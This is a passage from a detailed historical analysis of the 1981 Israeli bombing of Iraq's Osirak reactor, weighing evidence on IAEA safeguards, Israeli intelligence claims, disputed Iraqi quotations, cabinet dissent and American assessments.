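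Defenders of the safeguards often cite the amount of handling a diversion would have involved. Reiter, drawing on Richard Wilson, the physicist Anthony Fainberg and a *New York Times* report of French statements, says that one bomb's worth of plutonium would have required some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool. Each rod was about a meter long and weighed up to 20 kilograms.

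The estimate of 1,200 movements depends heavily on how often inspectors came. The State Department's worst case assumed 20 to 30 uranium elements in the reactor at a time, replaced every six weeks, or 150 to 200 a year. Inserting and removing each one once takes only 300 to 400 movements. But if the operators also had to empty the reactor before each fortnightly inspection and refill it afterward, they would have made about 50 movements each time, or 1,300 a year. With three inspections a year, the total would have been well under half of that. So the estimate is a good argument that a diversion would have been caught under the fortnightly inspections the IAEA intended, but a weaker one under the three a year that Richter knew.

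Other critics pointed to the war with Iran. After the Iranian air raid of September 1980, Iraq kept inspectors out for a few months, saying the site was unsafe. Cranston said that the French had also gone home for more than six months. Reiter says that some French technicians stayed and could reach the fuel, and that the IAEA later accounted for all of it. American officials did not know at the time. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021) reports that the State Department cabled Paris on 11 October 1980 to ask whether any French officials were still there and had access to the fuel.

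The episode is good evidence that a crisis could weaken oversight by inspectors and French technicians at the same time, but it is less convincing evidence that Iraq could have used such a crisis to make plutonium, because a reactor has to run for months to produce much of it. Reiter believes Iraq could not have operated Osirak without foreign technicians. If he is right, a war that drove them out would also have shut the reactor down.

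Blackouts raised a similar problem. When inspectors returned in January 1981, they worked at night under wartime restrictions and could use only flashlights in rooms with large uncovered windows. Gruemm says they still identified all the fuel. A blackout could have made cameras useless, as later critics argued, but to hide a diversion that way Iraq would have had to keep the reactor hall dark for months while French staff worked in it. The IAEA could also act without proof of a diversion. Myron Kratzer, a former American negotiator on safeguards, told the committee that the agency could demand a special inspection whenever its information was inadequate. If the agency couldn't verify that nothing was missing, it could report the country to its governing board on that basis alone.

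Richter was right that inspectors had no access to the hot cells in 1981. The reply was that they would have gained access as soon as nuclear material entered the cells, and that Iraq would have broken the treaty if it failed to declare this. That reply is weak if the concern is that Iraq would break the treaty. Gruemm gave a better answer. He argued that Iraq couldn't use the hot cells to separate plutonium until it had some, and that the plutonium could only have come from Osirak. Reiter adds that foreign technicians regularly worked near the cells and would have known if Iraq was using them to separate plutonium.

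Richter's opponents also attacked his standing. Gruemm pointed out that Richter had never been to Iraq, which Richter confirmed to the senators, and other critics said that he had not been assigned to it and offered no specific facts. He could not have gone, though, because Iraq had admitted only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors since 1976. His lack of first-hand knowledge weakens his claim that Iraq had a weapons program, but not his account of the inspection rules, which he knew from his job. His prepared statement said Osirak could make 17 to 24 kilograms of plutonium a year. Under questioning, he conceded that Iraq would have needed more pumps and cooling equipment to do this, which the French might have noticed, and he lowered his estimate to about one bomb a year.

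The IAEA's officials had a stake in the argument too. Sigvard Eklund, the agency's head, maintained that Iraq would have found it very difficult to make a significant amount of plutonium undetected. The Wilson Center's *Attack on the Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre, 7 June 1981* (1981), an archive entry for one of his statements, describes the IAEA's public response as a counter-campaign to restore its credibility. Kouts, who had less at stake, answered both yes and no when a senator asked whether safeguards would have caught Iraq. He thought that a clever operator could defeat the accounting, but that inspections revealed so much about a country's facilities that other governments would become suspicious anyway, as they had with Iraq.

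The IAEA's defenders have the better case on rapid production, which would have required a blanket, extra cooling and repeated deliveries of French fuel. CIA analysts agreed in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* that Iraq would have had difficulty hiding a blanket from the IAEA or the French. Richter's case is stronger for a small, slow effort, particularly if Iraq had limited the IAEA to a few announced visits a year.

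### The precautions France kept secret

France had taken further precautions, some of which it hid from Iraq. Daragahi describes a State Department cable about a meeting in Paris on 25 July 1980, at which a senior French official asked American diplomats for absolute secrecy. The main precaution was to irradiate the HEU before delivery, which the official said would make it "not usable as a weapons material". France would also allow only one shipment of uranium into the reactor at a time, and have its technicians watch over the fuel in transit.

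The official exaggerated, since a short irradiation makes HEU harder to extract but leaves nearly all of it in the fuel. Daragahi's description of the fuel as "chemically altered" is misleading for the same reason. Iraq might have used its hot cells to recover the HEU. It is unclear which measures the Iraqis did not know about. They would presumably have discovered the radioactivity when they unloaded the fuel.

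It is also unclear whether France told Israel about the precautions it was hiding from Iraq, according to the National Security Archive briefing republished by Shafaq News. The agreement on French staffing was secret too, until the week of the Senate hearings. Senator Paul Sarbanes objected that an agreement nobody knew about could not have influenced anyone's judgment of the danger, and Richter asked why France would hide something so reassuring. The cable partly explains the secrecy, since France could hardly publicize precautions it was hiding from Iraq. But Iraq had signed the staffing agreement, so this does not explain why that was kept secret. If Israel did not know about these measures, they could not have reassured it, even though they made a diversion harder.

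### If Iraq had expelled everyone

Oversight could not have stopped Iraq from cheating openly. Iraq could have sent the inspectors and the French technicians home and given three months' notice that it was leaving the treaty. Gruemm accepted that deterrence depends on the Security Council's response as well as on detection. The State Department thought Israel's real worry was that other governments would not respond strongly enough to an Iraqi weapons program, however much warning the inspectors gave.

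After an expulsion, Iraq would have had only the fuel already in the country. In June 1981 that was a single load of HEU, too little for a bomb. Later it could have been two loads, the most France would reportedly allow at a time.

Those two loads would not have made enough plutonium for a bomb. The CIA's 1983 figures imply that a load would last about two months with a blanket in place and yield roughly 1.7 kilograms of plutonium. Two loads would have given Iraq a little over 3 kilograms after four months, well below the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms and also below the 5 kilograms that Warren Donnelly of the Congressional Research Service allowed for a sophisticated design. Iraq would have needed about five loads to reach 8 kilograms, and would have had to run the reactor without French help.

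Taking the HEU directly was the more serious danger. Donnelly estimated that two fresh loads would be enough for one weapon, and that Iraq might finish it within a few weeks or months if it had already designed and built everything else. But he thought it implausible that Iraq could divert so much fresh fuel. There is also no sign that the rest of a weapon was nearly ready. Iraq did set out to use its safeguarded fuel in 1990, when it had more HEU than those two loads contained, but it still had no bomb when war began the following January.

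A more patient Iraqi government could have stayed within the rules until the last moment. Albert Carnesale of Harvard told the Senate committee that if Iraq had declared its plutonium separation, the separation plant would simply have come under safeguards. Iraq could therefore have built up a legal stock of plutonium under inspection, then seized it and left the treaty. This version of the scenario is the hardest to dismiss, because inspectors would have had nothing illegal to report until it was too late to prevent the seizure. But France would have had to keep supplying fuel for the years it took the stock to grow.

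Israel argued that it could not wait for an expulsion, because bombing a running reactor would expose the people of Baghdad to lethal fallout. Donnelly thought this very unlikely. He calculated that the radiation would be far below a lethal dose even if a bomb vaporized the core, half of the radioactive material rose into a cloud, and half of that fell on the city. His method understates the danger, since he treated the fallout as if it were radium, which is much less radioactive than the fresh contents of a reactor. Still, ordinary bombs would be far more likely to scatter pieces of fuel around the site than to vaporize them. Kouts guessed that the contamination would reach about 1,000 feet. An attack after start-up would have spread more contamination and been harder to justify, but it would probably still have been possible.

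### The sites inspectors later missed

IAEA inspectors kept visiting Tuwaitha during the 1980s but did not find the large secret enrichment program Iraq was building. This confirms Richter's complaint that the IAEA checked what governments declared and did not search for anything else. The State Department had also told the Senate committee in 1981 that the agency had no authority to search for secret sites.

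The failure does bear on Osirak, because Iraq could have carried out two stages of Richter's scheme out of sight. It might have prepared uranium elements in one undeclared building and separated plutonium in another, and inspectors with no right to enter might never have known. But it would have had to irradiate the uranium in Osirak, moving tons of it through an open pool in a building that inspectors visited and French technicians worked in. Enrichment has no stage that requires an inspected reactor, so Iraq could hide the whole process. The comparison is less reassuring after 1989, when the French staff were due to leave and the only remaining safeguards would have been the inspectors, their cameras and the limits on Iraq's fuel.

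## The Israeli intelligence case and the doubts inside Israel

On 8 June 1981, Israel announced its reasons for the raid, and its ambassador forwarded the announcement to the United Nations, where it became the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). The government said it knew the reactor's purpose from sources "whose reliability is beyond any doubt", but named none. Later that year, the Foreign Ministry and the Atomic Energy Commission jointly published a longer defense, the Government of Israel's *The Iraqi nuclear threat* (1981).

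Later writers have supplied much of the argument. Rafael Ofek, a former Israeli intelligence analyst, gave an insider's account in Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*. Ford, a US Air Force pilot, relied heavily on Shlomo Nakdimon's book and also interviewed Israeli policymakers for *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2005). Most of the evidence in these accounts concerns things that Iraq bought, tried to buy or said in public. Nearly all of it has an innocent explanation, though some of these explanations are much more convincing than others.

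### What Iraq bought and tried to buy

Israeli suspicion began with Iraq's request for a gas-graphite reactor in late 1974. Ofek points out that France had used reactors of this type to make plutonium for its own weapons. Gas-graphite reactors can also generate electricity, but Ford, following Nakdimon, argues that a government interested in electricity could have ordered one of the newer American-designed power reactors that French companies were building. Iraq dropped the subject when it learned that it could not have a gas-graphite reactor. In Iraq's defense, a reactor that runs on natural uranium frees its owner from foreign suppliers of enriched fuel, which might appeal to any government that feared an embargo. But that independence is just as useful for making bombs, and Iraq then settled for a reactor that needed imported HEU and generated no electricity. The request is one of the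 hardest pieces of evidence to explain by civilian motives.

Ford also thought Osirak too advanced for Iraq, whose scientists had barely begun to use their Soviet reactor. The State Department partly agreed, telling the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Iraq did little or no state-of-the-art research and would not have done any in nuclear science even with Osirak. This mismatch is weak evidence of a weapons plan, because governments often buy research reactors for training or prestige before they have enough scientists to use them fully.

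Iraq's insistence on HEU looks more suspicious, but Israel's view of Caramel makes it weaker evidence. According to Ford's chronology, Israel's ambassador in Paris asked France in July 1977 to supply Caramel instead, and in January 1978 asked for a delay until France had tested it. The French replied that the fuel was unproven and was not what Iraq had ordered. Ofek writes that Israeli experts considered the Caramel proposal a smokescreen. They expected the fuel to be ready only after the reactors had been delivered and loaded with HEU, and they saw that Iraq could still make plutonium using Caramel. If they were right, Iraq turned down a fuel that it could not yet have used. A government with no interest in bomb material could still have agreed to switch later, so the refusal counts against Iraq, but not heavily.

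The case based on the laboratories is stronger. Ofek describes a French hot laboratory beside the reactor, which could have separated plutonium, and an Italian complex that included another hot laboratory and a workshop for making fuel. He considers the Italian hot laboratory's official name, a hall for chemical engineering research, a cover. Iraq could have used these facilities to practice preparing uranium for irradiation and extracting the plutonium afterward. But Ford goes too far in writing that the hot cell could have had no other purpose. Laboratories also use hot cells to produce medical isotopes and examine irradiated materials, and the French laboratory was modeled on one in Grenoble. The cells' importance depended on how much material they could process, and Warren Donnelly of the Congressional Research Service (CRS) told the Senate committee that he had no information about that.

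Iraq's uranium purchases are harder to explain. France supplied Osirak's fuel ready-made, so Iraq did not need its roughly 100 tons of yellowcake to run the reactor. That was also far more than a slow, secret plutonium effort at Osirak would have needed. The State Department's worst case of 150 to 200 uranium elements a year, at up to 20 kilograms each, would have used no more than 4 tons a year. Iraq's yellowcake contained roughly 80 tons of uranium, enough for about twenty years at that rate, although a full blanket would have used it faster. The purchases therefore suggest plans well beyond Osirak. Iraq may have wanted fuel for a future power plant, or material for a bigger plutonium reactor or for enrichment. The purchases are better evidence of a long-term wish for nuclear independence than of Osirak's purpose.

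### Oil and hostility

Israel's defenders also asked why a country with so much oil needed nuclear technology. The *Times* of London had argued in a July 1980 editorial, which the Senate committee reprinted, that Iraq had a fast-growing population of about thirteen million and could sensibly want to make its oil last longer and depend on it less. Oil-rich Iran had also had grand nuclear plans under the Shah. But the *Times* was not reassured, because it thought that joining the nuclear club would appeal to Saddam's vanity and that nobody seriously disputed that Iraq would be able to make weapons by about 1985.

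Oil mattered more as leverage over Iraq's suppliers. According to CRS, Iraq had provided over 20 percent of France's imported crude before its war with Iran, but only 3.6 percent by December 1980. The Israeli government accused two European governments, evidently France and Italy, of helping Iraq in return for oil. Some French reassurances also did little to answer Israel's worries. Ford reports that in January 1979 the French prime minister, Raymond Barre, told Israel's foreign minister that Saddam had given up the idea of destroying Israel. In July 1980 the French ambassador argued that an Iraqi bomb would be lunacy, since dropping it on Israel could kill many thousands of Arabs. Israel could not test these opinions about Iraqi motives and had little reason to rely on them, since France stood to profit from the deal.

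Nobody doubted that Iraq was hostile to Israel. It had never signed an armistice after the 1948 war. According to Ramberg's Arms Control Association article, it sent hundreds of tanks to the Syrian front in 1973. In October 1978 one of its ambassadors declared that war was the only solution. This hostility gave Iraq a motive to want a bomb, but other Arab governments were also hostile to Israel and had no weapons program. Ford adds that Israel saw Saddam repeatedly use chemical weapons against Iranians and Iraqis, but the well-documented attacks came after the raid, so Israel cannot have had that evidence when it struck.

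### The quotations

At a press conference on 9 June 1981, Begin quoted the Baghdad newspaper *al-Thawra* of 4 October 1980 as telling Iranians not to fear the reactor, because it was intended for use against "the Zionist enemy". The quotation seemed to settle the question of Iraq's intent, but it does not appear in that issue. CRS researchers obtained a translation for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee of the article that *al-Thawra* did print about the reactor, which said it was built for peaceful purposes.

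The researchers found something similar in an editorial of the same date in another Baghdad paper, *al-Jumhuriyah*. It said that the reactor could not threaten Iran, because Iraq regarded the Iranian people as brothers. It also said that Begin and other Israelis saw the reactor as a grave danger to Israel. Someone had apparently joined the two remarks and turned an Iraqi account of Israeli fears into an Iraqi threat.

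On 14 June the Israeli newspaper *Davar* reported that the Foreign Ministry had ordered its diplomats to stop using the quotation. The only source anyone had found for it was a report by an Israeli newspaper's Arab affairs correspondent. Israel's UN ambassador had planned to base part of his Security Council speech on the quotation.

Accounts also differ on the source of the line. In its announcement of 8 June, the government attributed the same idea to Saddam. A day later, Begin attributed it to the newspaper. Ford, writing 24 years after the CRS report, quoted it as genuine and credited it to Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister.

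A remark from September 1975 has a similar history. In Ford's version, Saddam told an interviewer that the agreement with France was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". A list of quotations that circulated in Washington after the raid worded the remark slightly differently and cited the Beirut magazine *al-Usbu al-Arabi* of 8 September 1975. The CRS researchers checked that issue and found an article about Saddam's visit to Paris, but not the remark. The original has not been found. Saddam may still have said it, since the magazine could have printed the interview in another issue and translation could explain the different wording. But the quotation is too poorly sourced to use as evidence.

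The Washington list contained eight quotations in all. The table shows what the researchers concluded about the other six.

| Attributed to | Substance | What CRS found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naim Haddad, member of Iraq's ruling council, 1977 | The Arabs must get an atom bomb | Correctly quoted from a newspaper; he was responding to reports that Israel might have nuclear weapons |
| Saddam, 19 August 1980 | Destroying Tel Aviv with bombs would be better than a boycott | Correct, but he did not mention nuclear bombs |
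| Saddam, 21 July 1980 | Arab nations would be able to use atomic weapons | A reporter's account of what Saddam implied, after Saddam had denied having a bomb program |
| Saddam, early 1980 | Military use of the atom requires a high scientific level | Correct, but he was explaining how far Iraq was from that level |
| Iraq's ambassador to Brazil, September 1979 | If Israel has a bomb, Iraq may develop one too | No source given; speech not found |
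| Iraq's oil minister, November 1976 | An atomic bomb should be a joint Arab project | Newspaper not available to check |

Of these statements, Haddad's best supports Israel's case, because a senior member of the government openly called for an Arab bomb. The July 1980 report also deserves more weight than CRS gave it. CRS thought the list had taken the report out of context, because the preceding paragraphs of the article reported Saddam's denial that Iraq meant to build a bomb. But the quotation on the list also mentioned the denial, and the reporter, Robert Fisk, who heard it in person, still thought Saddam had hinted several times at a future Arab weapon.

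British officials received similar material. A Foreign Office file described in NonPro Archive's *Pages 135-136 from FCO 84179* (2023) contains Israel's announcement and excerpts of Iraqi statements. The genuine quotations suggest that some Iraqi leaders liked the idea of an Arab bomb, but none mentions an order to build one or ties Osirak to such a plan. Recordings of Saddam's meetings later showed that he was far more explicit in private.

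### What Israeli intelligence could see

Israel knew a great deal about the construction work. Nahum Admoni, deputy head of the foreign intelligence service Mossad, led a group called New Era, made up of Mossad operatives, military intelligence officers and scientists from the Atomic Energy Commission. Ofek describes how the army's signals intelligence unit first found telegrams about Osirak by searching international traffic for technical words, then found it worked better to search for the telex numbers of the companies involved. The unit also intercepted telephone calls between Baghdad and Paris, and needed so many translators that the intelligence services had to gather their French speakers. By early 1980 the analysts were so well informed that they knew which room a welding machine was in when workers at the site lost it.

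Israel also had pictures of the excavations and, according to Time, engineering blueprints of the whole reactor. Unmarked Israeli planes flew over the site in September 1980. This intelligence helped Israel follow the schedule and plan an attack, but French contractors had no reason to discuss an Iraqi bomb project in telegrams about pipes and concrete. Ofek says Israel acquired further evidence of the program's military side, yet his examples are about construction, suppliers and fuel shipments. He does not describe an intercepted order, a weapon design or a budget.

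Ford reports one item closer to direct evidence of intent. In December 1977, Iranian officials told Israel's foreign minister that Iraqis had assured them any nuclear weapon would be for use against Israel, not Iran. But Israel heard this secondhand from a rival of Iraq, and Iraqi officials might have said it to calm a worried neighbor even if they had no weapons plan.

Israel's Defense Ministry published more of its files on the raid in June 2021. The Times of Israel's *40 years after Iraq reactor raid, IDF reveals Ilan Ramon's fears* (2021) describes sketches of the site and the flight path, a partly redacted report on the operation, the written order to attack, the government's 1980 decision to plan the raid, and notes about the date. The ministry's own page, *Operation Opera*, adds photographs of the attacking teams, a letter from the air force commander, and a citation for bravery. Neither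 account mentions an assessment of Iraq's intentions, a forecast of when it might have a bomb, or minutes of the cabinet debate. Historians still depend heavily on participants' memories for these.

### The argument in the cabinet

Ezer Weizman, Israel's defense minister, chose an air attack as the best military option in early 1980 and then suspended the plan. He resigned in May after disagreements with Begin, who took over the defense ministry and told the air force to resume preparations. Ford thinks this change made it easier to order the raid and reduced the dissent the cabinet heard.

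There was still considerable dissent when Begin put the question of a strike to his security cabinet on 14 October 1980. According to Ramberg, Yigael Yadin, the deputy prime minister, Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, and others doubted that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon and that a strike would succeed, and they expected serious political damage. *Time* also lists the interior minister, Yosef Burg, and the education minister, Zevulun Hammer, as opponents, and reports that they and Yadin feared for relations with the United States. Ariel Sharon and Yitzhak Shamir supported Begin. One account in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations* says that about half of those who spoke in the cabinet's deliberations opposed the raid.

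Saguy's doubts are especially striking because Ofek and other analysts who followed Osirak worked in his directorate. But he can hardly have thought the reactor harmless, since the army intelligence chief, the post he held, had reportedly urged Iran to bomb it only weeks earlier. He seems to have objected to an Israeli attack at that time, rather than to the idea that Iraq might one day want a bomb.

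The officials' estimates of how much time Israel had ranged from one or two years to five or ten, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Time mentions an intelligence report that Iraq might start making two or three small weapons within a year, which helped prompt the cabinet committee's discussions. Some of this disagreement may come from the two routes to a bomb, since seizing the French HEU could have been quick, while making plutonium under inspection would have taken years. But Iraq did not have enough French fuel for even one weapon. The shortest forecasts assumed either that much more HEU would arrive soon or that Iraq could use its reactor in ways that the physics made very unlikely.

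Begin answered the doubters by invoking the Holocaust. The journalist Rodger Claire, whom Ramberg quotes, writes that nobody dared oppose Begin to his face. In Ford's less dramatic account, Begin favored an attack on 14 October but first wanted more talks with French and American diplomats. Soon afterward, Israel's ambassador in Washington told Begin that Iraq had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Begin called an emergency meeting and urged the cabinet to decide in principle to destroy the reactor, as most of its ministerial team had recommended.

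That figure was badly wrong if it referred to French fuel, of which Iraq had only about 12 kilograms. Iraq's Soviet fuel may account for some of the difference, but that fuel was less enriched. Thirty kilograms would have been enough for a bomb, so the error would have made waiting seem much more dangerous than it was. Ford does not say how much it influenced the ministers, and Begin had already made up his mind.

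Officials outside the cabinet also opposed the strike. Claire reports that Yitzhak Hofi, the head of Mossad, joined Saguy in pressing Begin to call it off when the immediate danger seemed to have receded. Hofi did care about the reactor, since his own deputy was leading the effort to stop it. Uzi Eilam, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, is usually counted among the opponents too, although his commission later helped publish the government's defense of the raid. So the heads of all three organizations represented in New Era appear to have had doubts about bombing.

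The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* lists Weizman and Shimon Peres, the leader of the opposition Labor party, among those against the raid. The dissenters feared for the pilots, Israel's new peace with Egypt and the wider region. They also assumed that Iraq could build another reactor and protect it better. All of these objections are consistent with believing that Saddam wanted a bomb.

Peres also had reason to hope that France would change course. François Mitterrand, who won the French presidency in May 1981, had criticized the reactor sale while in opposition. But Nakdimon reports that on 26 May the new French foreign minister promised to honor all existing agreements, which weakened the case for waiting. In January 1982 France promised to supply only fuel unsuitable for weapons, which suggests that Peres's hope had some basis, though by then the raid had changed the situation. Peres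 was also running against Begin for prime minister, and after the raid he and his allies suspected an electoral motive. NonPro Archive's *Pages 73-78 from Box 91139* (2023) summarizes a cable from the American ambassador, who thought that the election might have played a part but was not the main reason.

### Why the start-up date mattered

Israel said it could not wait because Osirak was about to start up. Its announcement gave two possible dates, the beginning of July or of September 1981, and Ofek says military intelligence had forecast July. The date remains in dispute, according to the National Security Archive briefing republished by Shafaq News. Earlier forecasts had been wrong; in July 1980, for example, Fisk reported the reactor would be ready in five months.

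The Israeli government argued that bombing a running reactor would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad. Anyone who accepted that argument had only weeks or months to decide whether to attack or give up the option.

But the best evidence of Iraq's intentions would have appeared only after that deadline. Once Osirak was running, other governments could have seen whether Iraq accepted fortnightly inspections and working cameras, whether it put large amounts of uranium around the core, and whether it ordered more fuel than its research required. Before start-up, Iraq would have behaved in much the same way whether it planned to misuse the reactor or wanted it for research, since it could not yet have made any plutonium there. Israel therefore had to decide while the evidence was still ambiguous, and its attack prevented anyone from learning how Iraq would have used the reactor.

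The deadline was probably less rigid than the government made it sound. Radioactive material builds up in a reactor as it runs, and operators normally test a new one at low power first, so an attack soon after start-up would have released much less than an attack a year later. Donnelly's estimates also suggest that the government greatly overstated the danger to Baghdad. Still, a looser deadline would have given Israel perhaps a few extra months at acceptable risk, and learning much from Iraq's behavior would have taken years.

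Attacking early also had a drawback for Israel. The announcement named enriched uranium as one of Iraq's two possible bomb materials, but a raid on an unfueled reactor could not destroy the HEU that Iraq already had. The deadline made sense for stopping plutonium production, but the next French delivery was the more important date for the HEU.

Other events affected the timing. Time counted five planned dates and reported that Israel canceled the first, in November 1980, because of the fighting between Iran and Iraq. The notes released in 2021 show that the army chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, had chosen 31 May 1981 but then postponed the attack by a week because Begin was due to meet Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, on 4 June.

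### Claims made after the raid

A few days after the attack, Begin announced that it had also destroyed a secret installation under the reactor. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Begin says raid destroyed secret installation, too*, he said it was 40 yards below ground and that Iraq had developed it to escape the IAEA's notice. Time gave the depth as 132 feet and reported that Begin changed it to 13.2 feet the next day. These are about 40 meters and 4 meters, so someone may have misplaced a decimal point.

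The correction made the claim much less alarming. Ofek puts the reactor's lower level at a depth of 15 meters, so a room 4 meters down would have been an ordinary part of the basement. A room 40 meters down would have been far below the rest of the building, and such a large excavation would have been hard to hide from the French builders. Ofek describes the building's dimensions in detail and mentions no secret chamber.

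France called Begin's claim a fantasy. Its foreign ministry said he could only have had in mind the building for the neutron guides, which carried neutrons to physics experiments. Time magazine thought this explanation was likely, but Gruemm identified the supposed laboratory as the vault for the control-rod machinery. They may have been trying to match a vague description to different rooms. Daragahi reports that American officials found no evidence of a "secret bunker", and that Israel answered a request for evidence with vague worst-case scenarios. According to CRS, as of 16 June Israel had made no further comment after the French denial.

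This claim and the *al-Thawra* quotation did not hold up, which undermines the government's assurance that its sources were beyond doubt. Their failure is weaker evidence on whether the decision to attack was reasonable, because Begin made both claims in public after the raid, and there is no sign that the secret chamber had figured in the October debate. Nor does it show that Israeli leaders invented a threat they did not believe in. In a private letter to South Africa's defense minister on 10 June, which the Wilson Center has published, Eitan called anyone who said that the reactor was only for research "wicked" and "cynical". He had no need to persuade a foreign public in that letter, though he may have wanted the approval of the friendly government he was writing to.

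The announcement of 8 June contained another error. The government said it had chosen a Sunday because the 100 to 150 foreign experts would be away on the Christian day of rest, and that none of them had been hurt, but a French technician had died. Ofek writes that an intelligence officer had studied the times of telephone calls from the site and reported that work almost stopped on Fridays and Saturdays but continued on a small scale on Sundays. The officer never learned whether anyone had used the finding.

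## What American officials concluded before and after the raid

American officials followed the same Iraqi purchases as the Israelis and exchanged intelligence with them, but did not want an attack. Their declassified files show how the evidence looked to a government that had similar worries but no strike to justify. However, what the officials said depended partly on their audience, because they wanted France and Italy to take the danger more seriously and Prime Minister Begin to take it more calmly.

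In July 1979, American diplomats told Italy of an "American strong belief" that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability, and asked what Italy was supplying. Italy assured them that its supplies complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and other international rules. *Report on the Italian "nuclear supplies" to Iraq* (1979), an Italian government file, records the exchange. "Nuclear capability" could mean a bomb or only the means to make one, and the diplomats had reason to sound certain because they were pressing a supplier for information.

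### The intelligence agencies' view in 1979

Three months later, the agencies were more careful. In the CIA's October 1979 memorandum, analysts wrote that they had "no hard evidence" that Iraq had decided to acquire nuclear weapons. They believed Iraq had decided to develop a nuclear industry that needed little foreign help, so that it would be able to build weapons later. They called their judgments largely speculative because the evidence was fragmentary and mostly ambiguous.

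The analysts based their case on Iraq's motives and the program's odd economics. Saddam wanted Iraq to dominate the region, believed that Israel already had nuclear weapons, and distrusted Iran. As early as 1975, according to a partly censored passage, Iraq was ready to spend millions of dollars to reach nuclear parity with Israel. It had also given research facilities priority over power plants, while burning off natural gas that could have met its energy needs. But the analysts noted that most of the technical signs also fitted Iraq's stated aim of becoming independent of foreign nuclear suppliers by the mid-1980s. Iraq was shopping so widely that it might not yet have had a fixed plan for getting a weapon.

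The analysts took this ambition seriously but thought Osirak was a poor way to achieve it. They considered making plutonium there extremely difficult and impossible to hide. Seizing the HEU would be quicker, but it would give Iraq a few weapons at most, possibly only one, and risk the loss of foreign help for its whole nuclear program. The analysts therefore expected Iraq to keep acquiring skills and equipment under cover of civilian work while doing some secret weapons research. They thought it would misuse its safeguarded reactors only as a last resort, which is roughly how it treated its HEU in 1990. They doubted that Iraq would try to build weapons before the late 1980s unless conditions in the region changed sharply.

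One report in the memorandum's annex suggests a more organized effort. Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom the analysts considered Iraq's best-trained nuclear physicist, had reportedly done weapons-related research and had permission to recruit nuclear engineers to help him. This is more specific about weapons work than anything in Israel's public case. But the analysts added that he might have done no more than feasibility studies, which a government might also commission just to keep open the option of building a bomb. They also admitted knowing very little about how Iraq's atomic energy commission operated.

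They predicted Israel's behavior less accurately. They expected Israel to raise louder alarms as soon as it had a plausible case, partly to justify an attack in advance, but assumed it would probably not do anything drastic until Iraq was about to acquire one or two usable weapons. Israel attacked well before that point.

### Italian technology and a report of plutonium

France had told Washington about its secret precautions at Osirak. American officials had no comparable reassurance about Italy, and they worried that Iraq could use what it learned from the Italians about reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from irradiated fuel, with any reactor it later acquired. The 1979 memorandum noted that the Italian radiochemistry laboratory was already operating, and that Italian and Iraqi scientists had discussed papers on reprocessing at a seminar that May. Italy said it had refused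 Iraqi requests for reprocessing technology.

Francesco Cossiga, Italy's prime minister, assured President Carter that no sensitive technology would go to Iraq. American officials welcomed this, but they complained in a State Department telegram of 14 August 1980, *Italy-Iraq Nuclear Transfer* (1980), that Italy still had not reported the results of its nuclear energy agency's investigation. By November, Cossiga had left office. The State Department's *Italian-Iraqi Nuclear Cooperation* (1980) shows that officials wanted his successor, Arnaldo Forlani, to rule out helping Iraq with reprocessing on a pilot or commercial scale. They evidently feared that the laboratory was only a first stage.

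By the end of 1980, American intelligence believed Iraq might already have received some plutonium from Italy, according to the National Security Archive briefing republished by Shafaq News. The briefing gives no amount, but a few grams would have been enough for chemists to practice handling and separating plutonium. In 1983, CIA analysts wrote only that Iraq had shown an interest in acquiring plutonium. That suggests nobody had confirmed the earlier report, though censors removed much of the 1983 assessment before its release.

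### Ambassador Lewis's warnings

Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador in Tel Aviv, warned Washington of a possible Israeli strike nearly eleven months before the raid. On 17 July 1980 he met Begin, who spent the entire meeting on his fear of an Iraqi bomb and asked that Carter stop further shipments of enriched uranium before it was "too late". Lewis reported that unless France changed its policy and Washington could reassure the Israelis, they would feel compelled to act alone, well before Iraq had a weapon. He thought this might happen within six months and did not rule out an air strike.

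In *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, a telegram sent two days after the raid, Lewis (1981) reminded the new secretary of state of these exchanges. On 29 September 1980, his embassy had reported hints that Israel was tempted to strike under cover of the Iran-Iraq war. Iranian jets bombed Tuwaitha the next day, and Lewis concluded that Israel had nearly carried out its own raid but dropped the plan because Iran struck first. He may have been right about the air force's preparations, but Begin did not put a strike to his security cabinet until 14 October.

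On 17 December, Lewis gave Begin the American assessment, which had hardly changed since 1979. The United States had no hard evidence that Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons, but the program's pace and scope exceeded Iraq's apparent needs. American officials believed that Iraq meant to give itself the option of building weapons later. Lewis warned that "precipitate action" would badly damage the prospects for peace in the region.

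He also told Begin that the French technicians still in the Baghdad area had no access to the nuclear site, although they did not think anyone had tampered with the HEU. In Reiter's account, some technicians stayed and could reach the fuel. The two accounts conflict unless they describe different weeks of the war. The news that the technicians had no access must have strengthened Israeli doubts about relying on French supervision.

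Lewis told Begin that American and Israeli experts were in "basic agreement" and differed only slightly on the earliest date Iraq could explode a nuclear device. He was trying to keep Begin's trust, so he had reason to stress what they shared. The two governments could also agree on how soon Iraq might have a bomb if it seized the French fuel and still disagree about how likely it was to try. American analysts had doubted in 1979 that it would.

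They also differed over how much risk to accept. Lewis did not defend the raid, which he thought could hardly have come at a worse time for American diplomacy. But he considered Begin's claim of a narrow window for attack credible "once you accept his premise" that an Iraqi weapons capability within one, two or three years would pose an unacceptable risk to Israel. American officials had not accepted that premise and preferred to keep pressing France and Italy.

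Historians cannot check how closely American and Israeli intelligence assessments matched, because few American intelligence reports from 1980 and 1981 on Iraq's intentions have been released, as the National Security Archive acknowledges in its briefing. The evidence of what American officials believed in the months before the raid comes mainly from telegrams, talking points and later summaries, which were often written to persuade.

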